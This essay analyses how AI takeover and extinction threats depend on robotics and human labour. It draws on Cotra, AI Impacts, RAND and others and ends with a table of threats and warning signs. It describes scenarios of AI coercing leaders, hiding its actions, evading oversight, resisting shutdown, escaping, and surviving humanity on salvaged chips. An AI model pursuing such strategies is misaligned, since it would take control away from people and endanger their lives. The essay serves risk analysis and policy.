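People are unreliable helpers in a crime because they can refuse, talk or notice that something is wrong. If each of n helpers has an independent chance q of exposing a plan, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ. The values of q in this table are illustrative.

| Chance that each helper exposes the plan | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers | 10,000 helpers |
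| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A conspiracy of a thousand people who all understand it would almost certainly leak, even if each were 99% likely to keep quiet. The bottom row might describe people who have little to reveal because they don't know what they are part of. Keeping helpers ignorant could therefore remove much of the protection that needing many people seems to give.

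People who refuse a task protect others mainly when they also report the request. If nine in ten people refuse, the requester has to ask ten on average to find one who accepts, and a typical RentAHuman listing in February attracted 29 applications.

Workers may not know enough to report anything. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a task's description but not its purpose. The site's data also labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including those posted through software, so a worker could not reliably tell who or what the employer was.

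Workers' ignorance also creates problems for the requester. A worker who doesn't understand the purpose of a job can't correct a bad instruction the way the baristas did when they warned that eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven. An AI without its own cameras also needs proof that people have done the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photographs and 31% for proof of identity, which would leave evidence for investigators. Work that could kill large numbers of people usually requires specialists or controlled materials, and specialists are more likely to recognise what they are making.

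The companies that handle the tasks and payments are better placed than any worker to detect a pattern. When Mehta and Deshkumar later applied seven simple screening rules to the February listings, the rules flagged 52, with only one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar say that a more sophisticated requester could get around the rules, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters need to recognise harmful combinations of tasks that each look harmless. A requester could also spread the tasks across several sites, none of which would see the whole plan.

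The police can close a marketplace, and banks can freeze its accounts. Punishing the helpers is harder if they believed the work was innocent. The same review lists liability for an agent's unlawful instructions as an unsettled question.

### Orders from a company or a government

These safeguards are weaker when the orders come from an employer. Staff are used to seeing only part of a project and keeping it confidential, and they may lose their jobs if they refuse. Andon Labs reviews Luna's decisions about its workers. A company that let such decisions take effect automatically would remove that check, and its employees might not notice.

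Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, or make a deal with a government for protection. A cooperative government could provide land, electricity, police and soldiers, make the AI's activities legal, and use the law against people who objected.

Secrecy would also matter less. Governments have committed very large crimes without hiding them, because enough people obeyed. The risk of a leak makes a private conspiracy of thousands fragile, but it is a poor guide to how many people will follow an official order they know to be wrong.

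Rival governments, courts and a country's own officials could still resist. The leader, and any AI behind the leader, would also need soldiers and workers to keep obeying. In some revolutions they have stopped obeying, and a government whose army won't fire on a crowd can fall within days.

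## Threats that wait until machines can replace human labour

A leader, or an AI behind one, needs the obedience of soldiers and workers only while nothing else can do their jobs. Some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI would require machines that can replace human labour. These are *bounded threats*, which nobody can carry out until a missing capability arrives, in this case a physical one. Human extinction is the clearest example, at least if the AI that causes it is to survive. An AI takeover that leaves people alive may be possible before such machines exist.

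### What self-sufficiency requires

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term Cotra thinks has become too vague. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she sets the test as whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The AIs would need robots to repair power equipment and buildings just to keep running. They might grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once they could make no more room that way, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against solar storms.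 Cotra says today's AI clearly can't do all this.

The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could run power stations through robots, but people still ran them all. If everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build the robots in time to save the grid. Cotra sees this as an advantage of her definition. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable of it.

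She treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But her definition is stricter than necessary for this argument, because an AI that could not yet make chips might still outlive humanity if existing chips lasted until it could make more.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI would be unlikely to survive if it wiped out humanity before machines could replace human labour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because people run the power plants and make and install replacement parts. Data-centre chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes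 one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, they are far apart, and their engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship.

AI Impacts thinks that leaving all this to be worked out afterwards would be an unacceptable gamble for an AI with long-term goals, because it could not be sure of its skills without testing them. Dexterous robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people are dexterous and still couldn't run a chip factory. Testing the skills in advance would also be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

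However, people might notice an AI practising and not mind. Chipmakers and AI companies want to automate their factories, so an AI could openly practise everything it needed, and each success would look like ordinary progress. This last point is a good reason to doubt a sudden attack in today's economy, but it gets weaker as automation advances.

The argument also assumes that the AI has a goal it must survive to achieve. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. It compares cases where such a system kills anyway to murder-suicide, which does happen among people.

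One reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought it was an open question how long.

### Salvaged chips and solar panels

Commenters discussed that question under *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay about AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly and with little computing hardware. One imagined that everyone had died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search for more chips and panels, and each set they find runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades, especially if kept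 clean and cool. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

A sceptic replied that the grid would collapse within days and that generators would break down within weeks or months. The first commenter answered that a solar panel doesn't need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down during a power cut, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wire. The sceptic conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Earlier, the sceptic had guessed that AIs that hadn't automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

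The chips might last that long. The first commenter guessed that big data centres would hold hundreds of millions of them. Suppose the AI could salvage 100 million, that each ran for six years, and that chips in storage did not age:

100 million chips × 6 years = 600 million chip-years

The AI could then run a million chips at a time for 600 years, or ten million for 60 years. These figures are optimistic, because stored electronics corrode and abandoned buildings leak. Still, the short life of each chip seems a weak reason to think the AI would die out. A more important uncertainty is how much computing the AI needs. By Erdil's estimate, one good chip does about as much computation as a human brain, so a million chips might support a million minds. If controlling each robot took 10,000 chips, a million chips would support only 100 robots.

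The robots may be a tighter limit. A population of robots grows only if each one builds more than one working successor before it wears out:

R = b × L × q

Here b is the number of robots that each robot builds per year, L is its working life in years, and q is the share of new robots that work as well as their builders. The population grows if R, the product of these three numbers, is above 1. If each robot built one a year and lasted two years, the population would grow if 80% of the new robots were good enough (R = 1.6) and shrink if only 40% were (R = 0.8). Nobody has measured these numbers for robots made from scrap. Sceptics suspect that each generation would be less precise than the last and that the building work would wear out the original machines. Figure's public record at BMW covers only 1,250 hours of work, which is little evidence of whether a robot would last for years.

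The AI would eventually have to make new chips. The first commenter thinks it could use a much simpler process than today's, which companies designed to keep costs low. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits and are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines, but they are so slow that an AI might need millions of them in huge warehouses. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might find it worthwhile.

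The salvage argument assumes an AI that already controls robots as well as a person does. The students' robots could cook a meal because a person was steering them. Figure's policy failed at nearly half of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and rebuilding an industry from scrap is much harder than those chores, so the lag still matters. But the argument suggests that an AI might need only a few thousand capable robots, rather than the hundreds of millions Lee has in mind. Slow mass production may therefore do less to protect people's lives than their jobs. Even so, a patient AI would have good reason to wait for a safer opportunity.

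### Machines that grow

Self-sufficient AI might not need ordinary robots. Cotra suggests that AIs may eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In her debate with Lee, she said this might begin with very intelligent AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research. If that worked, the AIs could bypass much of the industry they now depend on.

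Self-replicating machines are attractive because they could multiply quickly. A machine that weighed a trillionth of a gram and doubled every two hours would become a million tonnes of machines after 80 doublings, in less than a week. Bacteria can double faster, but they run out of food long before they reach such a total. Besides copying themselves, the machines would have to do useful work, such as generating electricity or computing. Brains are powerful computers grown from living cells, but nobody knows how to build one to order.

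Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution eventually, though it might take decades. The sceptic in the discussion under Byrnes's essay granted that such technology might exist, but expected it to take at least a year of real-world experiments.

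This route is the hardest to forecast. Robots' success rates at folding towels are almost no help in predicting it, and people could do the laboratory work, perhaps as ordinary employees of a biotechnology company. A long lag in robotics would therefore be only weak evidence that self-sufficient AI was far away.

### What RAND found

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Its team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explained the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*.

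The team concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, though only in enormous quantities.

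Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the last is necessary because the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

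AI Impacts and RAND both emphasise AI's dependence on people but draw different conclusions from it. AI Impacts argues that an AI that wanted to survive would not kill everyone. RAND argues that an AI would fail to kill everyone whether or not it wanted to survive, because it would lose power while some people were still alive. RAND's argument is more reassuring about an AI that is indifferent to its own survival.

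The argument has a gap because some kinds of harm continue after their cause has stopped. The gases RAND considered stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so an AI that had already released enough of them would not need to keep running. It would first have to organise the production of a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it, and RAND admits that it doesn't know how AI would help with this. The argument is also limited because RAND asked only about complete extinction, so a disease that left 800,000 people alive would not count.

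### From needing people to sparing them

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do so by killing everybody. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

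The example is good evidence that taking control requires far less killing than causing extinction. But Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could carry out its threats, so the example is weak evidence that an AI could take control without physical bodies. An AI would need human soldiers, or weapons that worked without them. However, it could use people for this while it still depended on them, and AI Impacts' argument includes no reason for it to avoid this.

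Cotra has the same reservation about her own milestone. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. AIs could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, in which case people's usefulness would protect them only until they had built the machines that would replace them.

An AI that depended on human labour could still do without a great many people. Even if today's AI systems needed 80 million people, near the top of Cotra's guess, that would be only about 1% of the world's population. The true number is larger, because those people would need farmers, doctors and others to support them. Dictators have always depended on workers and soldiers, yet Stalin had huge numbers of them killed or imprisoned.

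The abilities AI would need to cause humanity to lose control are mostly digital. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot do this. AI would first have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Only gaining access to real-world systems involves the physical world, and it doesn't require a robot that can replace a worker.

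AI's dependence on human labour also doesn't restrain a person who uses AI to do harm. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't care whether the data centres keep running afterwards and can do the physical work themselves, so mass murder would not have to wait for robots. Extinction would still be difficult, because RAND's point about isolated survivors applies here too.

### When rulers no longer need their citizens

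Machines could also take power away from ordinary people without any attack. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers with large oil revenues can often ignore their people. He warns that if machines did the work and the fighting, every state could become like a petrostate.

Automation would also change relations between countries. A small country with automated industry could produce more weapons than a much larger country without it. If an automated economy doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Competition would therefore push governments to automate even if they worried about the effect on their own citizens.

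*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument beyond taxes and armies. According to its abstract, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people could lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power. This would happen because machines became more competitive than people in almost everything society needs, including labour, decisions, art and companionship.

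The lag in robotics delays only some of these threats. AI can make decisions, produce art and keep people company without a body, and it could replace many office workers and the income tax they pay before robots are much use. Drivers, farm workers, power engineers and soldiers would keep their bargaining power for longer, because a strike or mutiny would still stop essential work. Political leverage might therefore shift for a time from office workers to manual workers.

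Binder doesn't regard the loss as inevitable, and the comparison with oil supports him. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Courts, elections and a free press don't disappear when a government's tax base changes, but they might be easier to remove once machines replaced police and soldiers, who can refuse a ruler's orders. A long lag would at least give countries time to decide who controls such machines and who owns the ones that replace other workers.

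### What would lift each limit

The table compares these threats with those that AI could carry out through software, people or existing machines.

| Threat | Physical need | Can people supply it? | What would lift the limit | Sign to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software attack on banks, hospitals or power companies | Computers and a connection | They already have | The lag sets no limit | AI breaks into well-defended systems unaided |
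| Attack with hijacked cars, drones or robots | Connected machines | Owners already do | Machines that are more dexterous and numerous | Millions of capable robots run the same software |
| Mass killing by a person using AI | Weapons or a laboratory | Yes | AI advice that replaces rare expertise | Novices complete specialist work with AI help |
| Takeover with human support | Soldiers, officials and technicians | Yes, while enough obey | AI that can organise and persuade people well enough | Officials follow AI decisions without review |
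| Takeover against nearly everyone's will | Force, guards and repairs | No | Reliable robots in large numbers | Armies and police forces need few people |
| Extinction that AI survives | Power and repairs, then new robots and chips | Only beforehand | Self-sufficient AI, or skilled robots with enough salvage | Robots build and repair robots without help |
| Self-copying microscopic machines | Laboratory research | Yes | A scientific breakthrough | An artificial system copies itself and does industrial work |
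| Citizens' loss of leverage | Machines that work and fight | No, since the threat is that machines replace them | Cheap, general-purpose robots | Governments rely less on wage taxes and recruits |

Some of these signs will be hard to interpret. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work of producing AI, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. She would like researchers to map every stage of AI production and record which tasks people do and which robots do. Running a power station or chip factory for a month with nobody on site would be more convincing than such a map or a count of robots, though a month is too short to reveal many slow faults.

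Lifting the limits could also make society more fragile. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. If robots had taken over repair work by then, too few trained people might be left to restore power and transport after an attack. This problem would grow even if the AI never became self-sufficient, because people would be losing the ability to manage without machines.

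Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run a capable AI. They recommend designing robots for particular jobs, requiring minimum security and banning the most dangerous combinations. They admit that a country could adopt few comprehensive restrictions without risking its competitiveness. The market may help, if Lee is right that specialised machines will remain cheaper than humanoids for most work. Limiting onboard computing seems especially useful, because a robot that relies on a distant data centre to run its AI becomes much less dangerous when someone cuts the connection.

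### Whether a long lag makes AI safer

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why digital ability might get well ahead before robots catch up. She distinguishes three levels of automation. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least something in an industry without people. Farming has not reached this level, since today's tractors and harvesters would produce nothing if people stopped farming. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

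Cotra expects AI research to pass through all three levels before AI production does, which includes chip factories and power plants. At parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be improving AI, compared with thousands of people now. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

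If she is right, a longer lag means robots will run on much more capable AI when they become useful. At the pace METR measured in November, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years, from 27 hours to more than a working year. That pace may not last, but even much slower growth would change the problems safety researchers face. Those researchers would also have better AI to help them, if they could trust it.

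The lag's main benefit is that people can still correct mistakes. While people run the power stations, they can shut down a data centre, and an escaped copy of an AI would depend on machines that people maintain. Shutting AI down would also do less harm now than later. Once machines grow the food and repair the water supply, switching them off could harm people almost as much as it harmed the AI. The delay probably makes the worst outcomes less likely, but only if people use it to learn how to control systems that keep improving.

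The value of the lag also depends on its cause. If robots lack good enough bodies, as Lee thinks, the lag will end gradually and visibly as companies design new machines and build factories for them. If robots mainly lack good enough minds, as Cotra thinks, companies may sell large numbers of mediocre robots that a software update later makes capable. With production doubling every year, an update that would reach tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026 could reach about 20 million at the end of 2034.
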